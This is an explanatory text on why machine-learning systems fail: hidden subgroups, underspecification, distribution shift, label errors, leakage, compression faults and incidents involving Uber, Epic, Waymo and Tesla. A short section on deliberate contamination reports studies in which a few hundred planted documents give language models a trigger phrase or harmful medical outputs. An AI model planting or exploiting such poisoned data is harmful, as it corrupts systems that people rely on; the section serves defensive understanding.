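Researchers have three main ways to look for such groups. They can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test data accordingly, but they may miss one. They can look through the mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did, but they may overlook a group with few cases. Or they can have a program sort the images into clusters by the network's internal values and compare the clusters' error rates.

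Clustering worked well on the images of collapsed lungs. Only 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. On the bone X-rays, clustering revealed almost nothing. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason clustering can fail. Training makes networks insensitive to details that are irrelevant to the label, so their internal values may not distinguish a subgroup that differs only in how the hospital took the picture.

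### Underspecification

Sometimes a wrong rule fits the data just as well as a right one. The three image patches from the earlier example were scored on how leg-like and how head-like they were. Here is how two very simple rules would classify them.

| Patch | Legs | Head | Rule 1: legs above 0.75 | Rule 2: head above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp post | 0.7 | 0.1 | no pedestrian | no pedestrian |
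| Pedestrian in dry weather | 1.0 | 1.0 | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| Pedestrian under umbrella | 0.8 | 0.0 | pedestrian | no pedestrian |

If the data contain no umbrellas, both rules score perfectly in training and testing. The rule the network learns may then depend on something unrelated to the data, such as the random initial values of its parameters.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models with about equally good test scores. To test the consequences, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. They also took a larger network that others had already trained on a far bigger image collection and adapted it 30 times, again varying only the random starting values. The table gives each group's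 average accuracy, followed by the standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varied within the group.

| Test images | 50 smaller networks | 30 larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The smaller networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied 24 times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of which network would do best on altered images. Scaling up greatly improved average accuracy, but the networks still differed from one another, and they differed more than the smaller ones on images with altered contrast.

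The same happened with ten networks for detecting eye disease caused by diabetes, which differed only in their random starting values in the last stage of training. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was expected because there were only 287 images from the new camera, but a statistical test indicated that sample size was unlikely to explain all of it.

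The three steering networks in the DeepXplore experiments diverged in a similar way, as did two of the pathology models that Grisi and colleagues tested more recently. CONCH and Hibou-L were equally good at telling tumours from normal tissue, at 97.1%, but CONCH had a median margin of 0.20 and Hibou-L had one of −0.44. The two models also differ in design and training data, so this isn't underspecification in the strict sense, but a developer choosing between them by accuracy alone would face the same problem.

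D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress-testing models for the behaviour a particular use requires. Developers can score subgroups separately, test on data from a new camera or hospital, or change one irrelevant detail of an image and check whether the model's answer stays the same. Since many models score equally well on ordinary tests, developers may be able to choose one that passes the stress tests without losing accuracy on ordinary cases.

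### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies describe three causes. The system may enter a part of its operating domain that the training data covered poorly, its developers may have trained it on simulations that differ from reality, or rare situations may become more common. Their example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used at one that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas.

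A shift exposes each of the four weaknesses in a different way. When rare cases become more common, version A's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.2%. A shortcut stops working when a new hospital uses different markers. If an emergency department uses the collapsed-lung network on new arrivals, every patient belongs to the hidden subgroup of untreated patients, so the relevant AUC is closer to 0.77 than to 0.87. With underspecification, two networks that had looked interchangeable can perform differently on images from a new camera.

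Some of the harm occurs without any shift. Version A gets 40% of rare cases wrong from its first day in use, even if they never become more common. A shift adds more such cases or new kinds of error. A test set split at random from the original collection gives no warning, because it has the same mix of cases and the same misleading clues as the training set.

Data can shift even within a single institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 detector on two groups of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first group and 0.67 on the second. The two data collection periods overlapped, but the second continued for almost a year after the first ended.

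### Reweighting, worst-group training and better data

The simplest way to protect rare cases is to count them more heavily in training. In the comparison of versions A and B, counting each rare case twice is enough to make version B the better choice. The National Academies recommend a form of this called cost-sensitive learning, which gives more weight to mistakes that could do more harm.

Reweighting can't supply information that the images lack. If missing a pedestrian counts more than ten times as much as a false alarm, the trained model will classify all 440 umbrellas and parasols as pedestrians. The car would then detect the 40 people but might also brake for the 400 parasols.

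Worst-group training changes the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, Σ pᵍ × Lᵍ, where pᵍ is the share of group g in the data and Lᵍ is the average loss within that group. Worst-group training minimises the largest Lᵍ instead, usually by giving more weight at each step to the group with the highest loss. Under this objective, version B, whose worst error rate is 10%, is better than version A, whose worst is 40%, however rare the difficult cases are.

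This requires developers to know the groups and label the training examples by group, so it does not directly protect a subgroup that nobody has noticed. A large network may also memorise its rare examples. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, and changing how much weight each group gets makes little difference, even if the network still fails on new rare cases. Developers can limit memorisation, for example by stopping training earlier, but they need new examples of each group to check whether that has worked.

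To counter shortcuts, developers try to break the link between the misleading clue and the answer. Zech and colleagues gave both hospitals the same rate of pneumonia, and the gap between the internal and Indiana scores disappeared. This result from a held-out site is encouraging, but a gap can shrink because the internal score is less inflated or because the model performs better at the new hospital, so developers should report both scores. The National Academies also suggest altering the backgrounds of training images, which could teach a network not to rely on snow to identify bears.

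Corrections applied after data collection have been less successful. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Kömen and colleagues combined a method that evens out differences in staining with one that corrects the models' representations, but performance still fell at other medical centres. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler networks, but this did not reduce the gap between hospitals.

One popular type of correction, which trains a network to ignore which source an image came from, can't work on data like those of the early COVID-19 detectors. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, a network that ignored everything distinguishing the sources would also ignore the signs of the disease. Developers in that position need new data that include both sick and healthy patients from each hospital.

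## When the data, the labels or the deployed model are themselves wrong

Suppose the company with the imaginary pedestrian detector fills the gap in its data by recording 20,000 people under umbrellas. It tells its labellers to draw a box only where a head is visible, so they leave out anyone whose head is hidden by a tilted umbrella. Training penalises the network for detecting those people, because the labels treat them as background. The test labels follow the same rule, so missing these people does not lower the detector's test score.

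Errors can enter at any stage of development. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) lists four: managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. A crew may record data with a misaligned sensor, or a labeller may draw a box around the wrong object. A script may put the same street into both the training and the test data. An outsider may plant false data, and engineers may install an untested version of the model.

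Such an error is hard to trace to its source in the finished network, because a wrong label changes many parameters slightly during training, and so do thousands of correct ones. One practitioner described a "pixel to torque" problem to Gopinath and colleagues, in which engineers struggle to tell whether the pixels, the training data or the model's internals caused a vehicle to act wrongly. Others said that each team looked after its own stage and nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that looked correct.

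### Label errors

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a model's predictions. Five people then checked each flagged example, except in the largest sets, where only a sample was checked. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, these checks confirmed 2,916 errors among the 50,000 validation images, or about 6%.

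That figure was a minimum, because nobody checked the images the program had not flagged. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators checked the whole validation set and found about 12% of the labels wrong. Some mistakes were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled as a pier, but others took research to identify. The annotators identified a supposed Saharan horned viper as an American sidewinder after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

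Relabelling doesn't settle every case either. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared this relabelling with an earlier one of the same images. For only 86% of the images, the two agreed on whether the original label was right.

A different weakness of driving data is missing labels. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four datasets, including the street-scene datasets KITTI and Cityscapes. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators identified with high confidence, the missing labels amounted to 2.4% of the original number in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. Without those restrictions, relabelling added 60% more objects to KITTI, but this overstates the problem because it includes regions that the original labellers had deliberately marked "don't care".

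Even a small share of wrong labels makes it hard to confirm that a very good model is very good. Take two models that say whether an image contains a pedestrian, one right 99% of the time and the other 99.9%. The test set has 10,000 images, and 3.3% of its labels are wrong at random. A model loses a mark when it is right and the label is wrong, or when it is wrong and the label is right. With a for true accuracy and e for the share of wrong labels, the measured accuracy is

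a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

| | 99% model | 99.9% model |
|---|---|---|
| Real mistakes | 100 | 10 |
| Mistakes counted by the test | 423 | 339 |
| Measured accuracy | 95.8% | 96.6% |

The better model makes 90% fewer mistakes than the other, but the test shows only 20% fewer. The test still ranks the two models correctly, but it can't support a claim of 99.9% accuracy, because about 330 of the better model's 339 apparent mistakes are errors in the labels.

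Wrong labels do more damage when the condition is rare. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated tests in which a language model had extracted the labels from radiology reports. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and the labels wrongly mark 10% of the 900 healthy ones as ill, 190 patients are labelled as ill. A perfect diagnostic model would detect the 100 who are ill, so it would appear to find only 53% of cases.

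Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited a benchmark for calculating clinical risk scores whose makers had used GPT-4 to help produce the answers. They concluded that at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the patient's notes, and that the original labels understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. The audit relied mostly on another language model. Physicians checked 50 cases, chosen because the old and new answers differed, so their results don't give an error rate for the whole benchmark.

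Random label errors make a good model look worse, but systematic ones, like the company's rule about visible heads, can make a bad model look better. This happens because the network learns the labellers' mistakes and scores higher on the test for repeating them. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced such errors more than smaller ones did. In the KITTI experiment, a detector trained on the original labels scored 78.5 out of 100 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. A general-purpose detector not fine-tuned on the original labels rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Much of the first detector's drop probably comes from small objects and the "don't care" regions, but a test with the original labels would not have revealed any of the drop.

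Independent relabelling is the main check. People often start with the examples the model gets wrong, because this finds bad labels efficiently. Of the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers got wrong, 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. A team that saves its detector's persistent failures as a set of "hard cases" should check the labels before using the set. But relabelling only the model's errors misses every example where the label is wrong and the model's output matches it. To find those, reviewers have to relabel a random sample that includes the apparent successes, using the safety requirement instead of the original labelling guide.

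Automatic checks catch only some labelling errors. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that no script could detect a lane marking placed wrongly in laser-scanner data, and that there was too much data to inspect by hand. The engineer's team trains a model and re-examines sequences with an unusually high loss, but a model trained on similar labels may miss the same errors. Penquitt and colleagues tested tools for detecting label errors on real errors in Cityscapes. The best tool found 44% of them, and 72% of its warnings were false. They also relabelled the Cityscapes validation images. Experts who reviewed these images found that the original labels omitted 11.1% of visible objects and the new labels omitted 3.8%.

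### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model is trained on information it will not have once deployed, such as information about the test set. If developers randomly split a video's frames between the training and test sets, nearly identical frames end up in both, and a network can score well by remembering them. Reusing a test set has a similar effect. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) warns that information leaks when developers evaluate one model after another on the same withheld data.

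*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The list includes only known problems, so it doesn't show what share of all papers have them. Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed civil war prediction studies in which complex models had appeared to beat simple statistics by a wide margin, and the advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors.

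In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for software that plans a car's path, lie within four metres of a training scene. They made a new split in which no district appears in both the training and test sets, and trained each model once on the old split and once on the new one. They compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on, although the version trained on the old split had often seen the same places on other drives. The benchmark scores each planned path from 0 to 100, and a path can score zero if it leaves the road or causes a collision.

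| Model | Average score, old split | Average score, new split | Paths scoring zero, old split | Paths scoring zero, new split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras or other outside sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

Average scores fell by a few points, but complete failures nearly doubled in two of the models. Ego-MLP can't recognise a place, so its small loss suggests how much of the difference comes from other changes in the training data. DiffusionDrive's gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction, and only 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on the old split also drew roads that no camera could see.

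Some evidence against memorisation comes from earlier researchers, who removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and saw no drop in a test that used partly artificial views of the streets. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with the other two camera-based models, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. They did not test whether the drop also occurs with artificial views. Memorising streets is not a fault in a car that will only drive on those streets, provided they don't change. But the inflated score is misleading when a company uses it to argue that the car is ready for a new district.

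Keeping verification data separate is the best protection. Developers should split the data by city, patient or recording date before training begins. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how software can find near-duplicates by comparing images, but this software may miss the same junction filmed on another day.

*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) proposes testing an existing split for leakage by copying some test images into the training data and measuring how much the score rises. In its experiments, leaking 10 to 20% of the test images raised the score sharply if the split had been clean, but by no more than 5% if it already leaked. A small gain suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, since the model might also have little room to improve.

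Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that researchers fill in a form explaining how they avoided each type of leakage. Such forms make people think about leakage, but *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models* notes that outsiders may be unable to verify the answers when the data are private.

### Deliberate contamination

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, January 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced a tiny share of language models' training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful medical statements but scored about as well as clean models on standard medical tests.

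Training a larger model on more text does not necessarily dilute false material enough to make the model safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes tests on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A few hundred planted documents made any of them produce nonsense in response to a particular phrase. The number hardly changed with size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. A data set can therefore be 99.99% clean and still contain enough bad documents to corrupt a model.

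Neither study tested a deployed safety system. The researchers put the material into the training data themselves, so they did not measure how hard it would be for an outsider to do so unnoticed. Both studies used language models, and the results may not carry over to a detector trained on images from a company's own cars. The second study also left open whether so few documents could cause failures subtler than nonsense output.

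The natural check is a provenance record, which shows where each item came from, who changed it and which version of the model used it. A digital fingerprint of a file shows whether the file has changed since the fingerprint was taken. If a supplier turns out to be unreliable, the developers can find its contributions, remove them and retrain the model. A practitioner interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues said that "any data without lineage is not trustable". But these checks can miss errors, because a trusted supplier can deliver false labels and a fingerprint taken after a file was contaminated will still match.

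### When the deployed model differs from the tested one

Developers usually train and test a network on powerful computers, then adapt it to a smaller processor in the product. They may store each parameter with fewer digits (quantisation) or remove parameters that seem unimportant (pruning). The product may also have a different camera or prepare the images differently.

Small changes can make the three-unit network from earlier give wrong answers. With a constant of 0.55 in its last unit, it classified all three patches correctly, reporting a pedestrian whenever its output was above zero. The table gives the output after three changes.

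| Version | Lamp post | Pedestrian in dry weather | Pedestrian under umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 0 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Constants rounded to the nearest 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| New camera that lowers both input scores by 10% | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| One bit flipped in the constant 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When rounding turns 0.55 into 0.6, the network no longer detects the woman under the umbrella, though its other two answers stay right. The new camera has the same effect. In both cases the network misclassifies the patch it had barely classified correctly before, and such patches are often the unusual ones.

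*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in real networks. Compressed networks had nearly the same overall accuracy as the originals but behaved quite differently on a small set of images, which tended to be unusual or hard to recognise. Changing the camera can also matter in practice, as it did for the diabetic eye disease networks described earlier.

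The last row of the table shows a hardware fault. Computers commonly store a number like 0.55 in 32 bits, and radiation or a failing memory chip can flip one of them. Flipping the least significant bit changes 0.55 by about 0.00000006, which makes no difference. Flipping the most significant bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 1.9 × 10³⁸. The network subtracts this number from every input, so it no longer reports any pedestrians.

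In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of such flips on 19 image classifiers. Most had at least one parameter in which a single flipped bit destroyed more than 90% of the network's accuracy. The researchers estimated that 40 to 50% of a network's parameters each contained a bit that, if flipped, could reduce its accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. They looked for the worst bit in each parameter, as an attacker would. A random fault is more likely to hit a bit that hardly matters, so these figures don't give the chance that a fault in service will be dangerous.

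Engineers should repeat the verification tests on the target hardware, with the production sensors and software, to catch errors from compression or a new camera. They should compare each answer with the original model's, because overall accuracy may barely change even when some answers do. This comparison misses changes that only affect inputs missing from the tests, so a company whose verification data has no tilted umbrellas would approve the rounded network.

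Tests before release can't catch a memory fault that occurs a year later. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flipped bits, and a regular checksum of the parameters can detect the rest. Neither helps if the processor computes a wrong result from intact parameters. Running the calculation twice and comparing the results can reveal a temporary fault, but a permanent defect in the processor may produce the same wrong answer both times.

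## Failures in service: cars and a hospital alarm

Most of the failures described so far come from experiments or from the imaginary pedestrian detector. Failures in service are harder to study because nobody can rerun an accident with one detail changed. Investigators work from logs, videos and interviews, and the company may dispute their conclusions. Four cases have detailed public records: a fatal crash of an Uber test car, a sepsis alarm used in American hospitals, Waymo's driverless cars passing stopped school buses, and Tesla crashes in poor visibility. Federal investigators have published final conclusions only on the Uber crash, so some of the evidence about Waymo and Tesla still consists of allegations.

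### The Uber test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, which had been in control for about 19 minutes. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

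The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software assigned each object a class and predicted where it would go next. The table shows how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
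| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors first detected the pedestrian when she was about 107 metres away. The car could have stopped in about 41 metres, even within the braking limits Uber had set. The system reported no sensor fault during the trip.

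The software's prediction failed. It combined an object's recent positions with a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It discarded the earlier positions whenever the class changed. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary. The software therefore kept treating a woman who was walking across the road as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. If it had kept her earlier positions, it could have calculated that she was moving towards the car's lane, even without classifying her correctly.

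By design, the software also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's speed, but only while it continued to classify the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software first delayed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber expected the operator to act during this delay, but the software did not alert her when it began. If the car still could not avoid a collision after the delay, the software was designed to give an alert and slow the car gradually, not brake hard to soften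 the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Under those limits, braking without the pause would not have helped much. The car was about 22 metres from her, and the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph, or at about 23 mph with the same maximum and the faster build-up that Uber adopted later. To avoid her, the car would have had to start braking during the four seconds in which its predictions were wrong.

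Two other defences failed. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system active and 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

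The operator, who was the last defence, had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again from six seconds before impact until about one second before. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

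The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Developers often use a learned component to classify objects. A shortage of people pushing bicycles in the training data could explain the changing classes, but that is a guess. The other faults were design decisions: discarding earlier positions, leaving out jaywalkers, holding back the brakes and doing without Volvo's system. Uber could have learned about jaywalkers from its own staff. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them, and their training used motorised dummies to prepare them for people crossing away from a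 crosswalk.

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, the software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, treated jaywalking as a possible goal, and braked immediately, even if that could only reduce the impact. Volvo's system stayed on, each car carried two employees, and a camera checked whether the one in the driver's seat was watching the road. Uber also limited testing to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and avoided the collision. The simulation is a reasonable check of the repair, but it covers only a crash Uber already knew about.

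### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better with early treatment. Epic, which sells electronic health records, supplies a proprietary model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals had the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

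The study used records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital system, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Epic had reported substantially better results.

The model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, so its sensitivity, the share of cases it detects, was about one-third. It also raised frequent false alarms, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A hospital can catch more cases by lowering the score that triggers an alert, but this also causes more false alarms. The AUC measures performance across all possible trigger scores, so a value of 0.63 suggests that no trigger score would have made this a good alarm.

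When the model missed a patient, it gave no warning, because a low score looks the same whether the patient is well or the model is wrong. Doctors and nurses could still recognise sepsis themselves. Wong and colleagues used past records, and their results don't show that a missing alert delayed anyone's treatment.

Epic disputed the study, and the disagreement was partly about what counts as a correct prediction. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis but defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The Michigan team considered that definition too imprecise to be clinically useful and also disagreed with Epic about when sepsis begins.

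Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and starts treatment at noon, and the model raises its first alert at three. The hospital's bill lists sepsis, so an evaluation that counts any alert for a patient with that code would record a success, while one that requires the alert to come before the doctor acts would record a failure. Both results can be calculated correctly from the same records, but only the second reflects whether the alert came in time to help the doctor.

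The study showed that the model performed poorly at one hospital system, by a definition that its clinicians accepted, but did not identify a missing condition. Michigan's patients may have differed from those in Epic's data, which would be a distribution shift, or the target may have been wrong, like the imaginary company's rule about visible heads. Because the model is proprietary, outsiders have fewer ways to find out which. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, some hospitals have reported success with the tool. The Michigan result can't show that they are mistaken about their own patients.

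A result from 2018 and 2019 does not apply to a later version of the model, which may perform better or worse. A hospital can protect itself by testing the version it uses on its own records and counting only alerts that come early enough to change treatment.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a hinged stop sign, called a stop arm, while students get on and off. In Texas and many other states, drivers must stop and wait until the signals end.

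On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a bus that was letting students off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the students, and past the stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, learned of the incident from a media report. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the investigation that NHTSA opened on 17 October. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been similar incidents.

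Waymo said the car could not see the lights or the stop sign from its angle and had kept a safe distance from the children, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses*.

Waymo gave a broader explanation in December, when it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) with NHTSA. Its software contains features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. These features caused no such trouble until a release on 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was waiting for a stopped school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

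Waymo says only that it changed its "method" for predicting what road users will do, not whether the method was learned, though such components often are. The fault came from combining the new predictions with an older rule that gave too much priority to clearing the way, so testing the rule with the old predictions would not have revealed it. The case illustrates why engineers should repeat all their tests after changing a component whose effects they can't trace.

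Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November so that the software no longer prioritized clearing the way over waiting for a bus with its signals on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Waymo says that its own monitoring found the first known event on 22 September, and that its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such incidents.

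Schools had their own evidence from bus cameras, which record passing cars. By November the school district in Austin, Texas, had listed 19 violations, including one in which a student was still in the road. The district said at least five happened after Waymo told it the problem was fixed, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, because the update took 12 days to reach the whole fleet.

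That can't explain the violations in January. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) put the Austin total at 24, while *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gave 23 and reported nine more in Atlanta since May 2025. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that Waymo had already refused such a request in December.

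The best documented violation after the fix happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a question to a remote assistance centre: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

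This failure differed from the one in the recall report. The software stopped the car and referred the question to an employee, which is roughly what engineers want when a component is unsure. The employee gave the wrong answer, and the car had no check that overruled it. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, so human drivers are not very reliable in this situation either. The NTSB has not yet published its findings on what the employee could see or on the probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

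The software may also have had trouble recognising the signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo met the district in December to review data on different light patterns and conditions. The meeting suggests a possible gap in Waymo's data but doesn't establish one.

Another violation followed on 25 March, and the NTSB added it to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the recall had fixed the defect. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March,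 according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Violations did not necessarily become more frequent after the fix, even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. If there had been 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 15 in the four months after, most would have come after it, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 3.75. NHTSA's public filing leaves out the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the change. The later incidents do show that the update did not end the problem. The cause may have been a weakness in the fix, a separate fault such as the wrong answer in January, or both.

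The query was still open on 20 November, when Waymo announced two more recalls. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that one concerned cars entering closed freeway lanes and the other intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic. California had just barred Waymo from its freeways after cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the country while it worked on a fix.

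### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must pay attention and intervene when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras' view.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into how well Tesla's FSD detects and responds to reduced visibility. It had reports of four crashes with FSD switched on. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* (CarComplaints.com) reports that a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in one crash and that the other three involved Model 3 cars.

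In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, and expanded it from 2.4 million to 3.2 million vehicles. The agency now listed nine crashes, one of them fatal, and defined the problem as a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately. It was also investigating six incidents that might be related.

In the additional crashes that NHTSA (2026) found in Tesla's responses, FSD either did not detect that its view was degraded or did not alert the driver in time. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Some alerts came only immediately before the crash, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026).

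At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 metres to stop for a stationary vehicle. Without braking, the car covers that distance in about 3.6 seconds, so the driver needs at least that much warning. If the alert comes one second before impact, the car crashes before the driver starts to brake.

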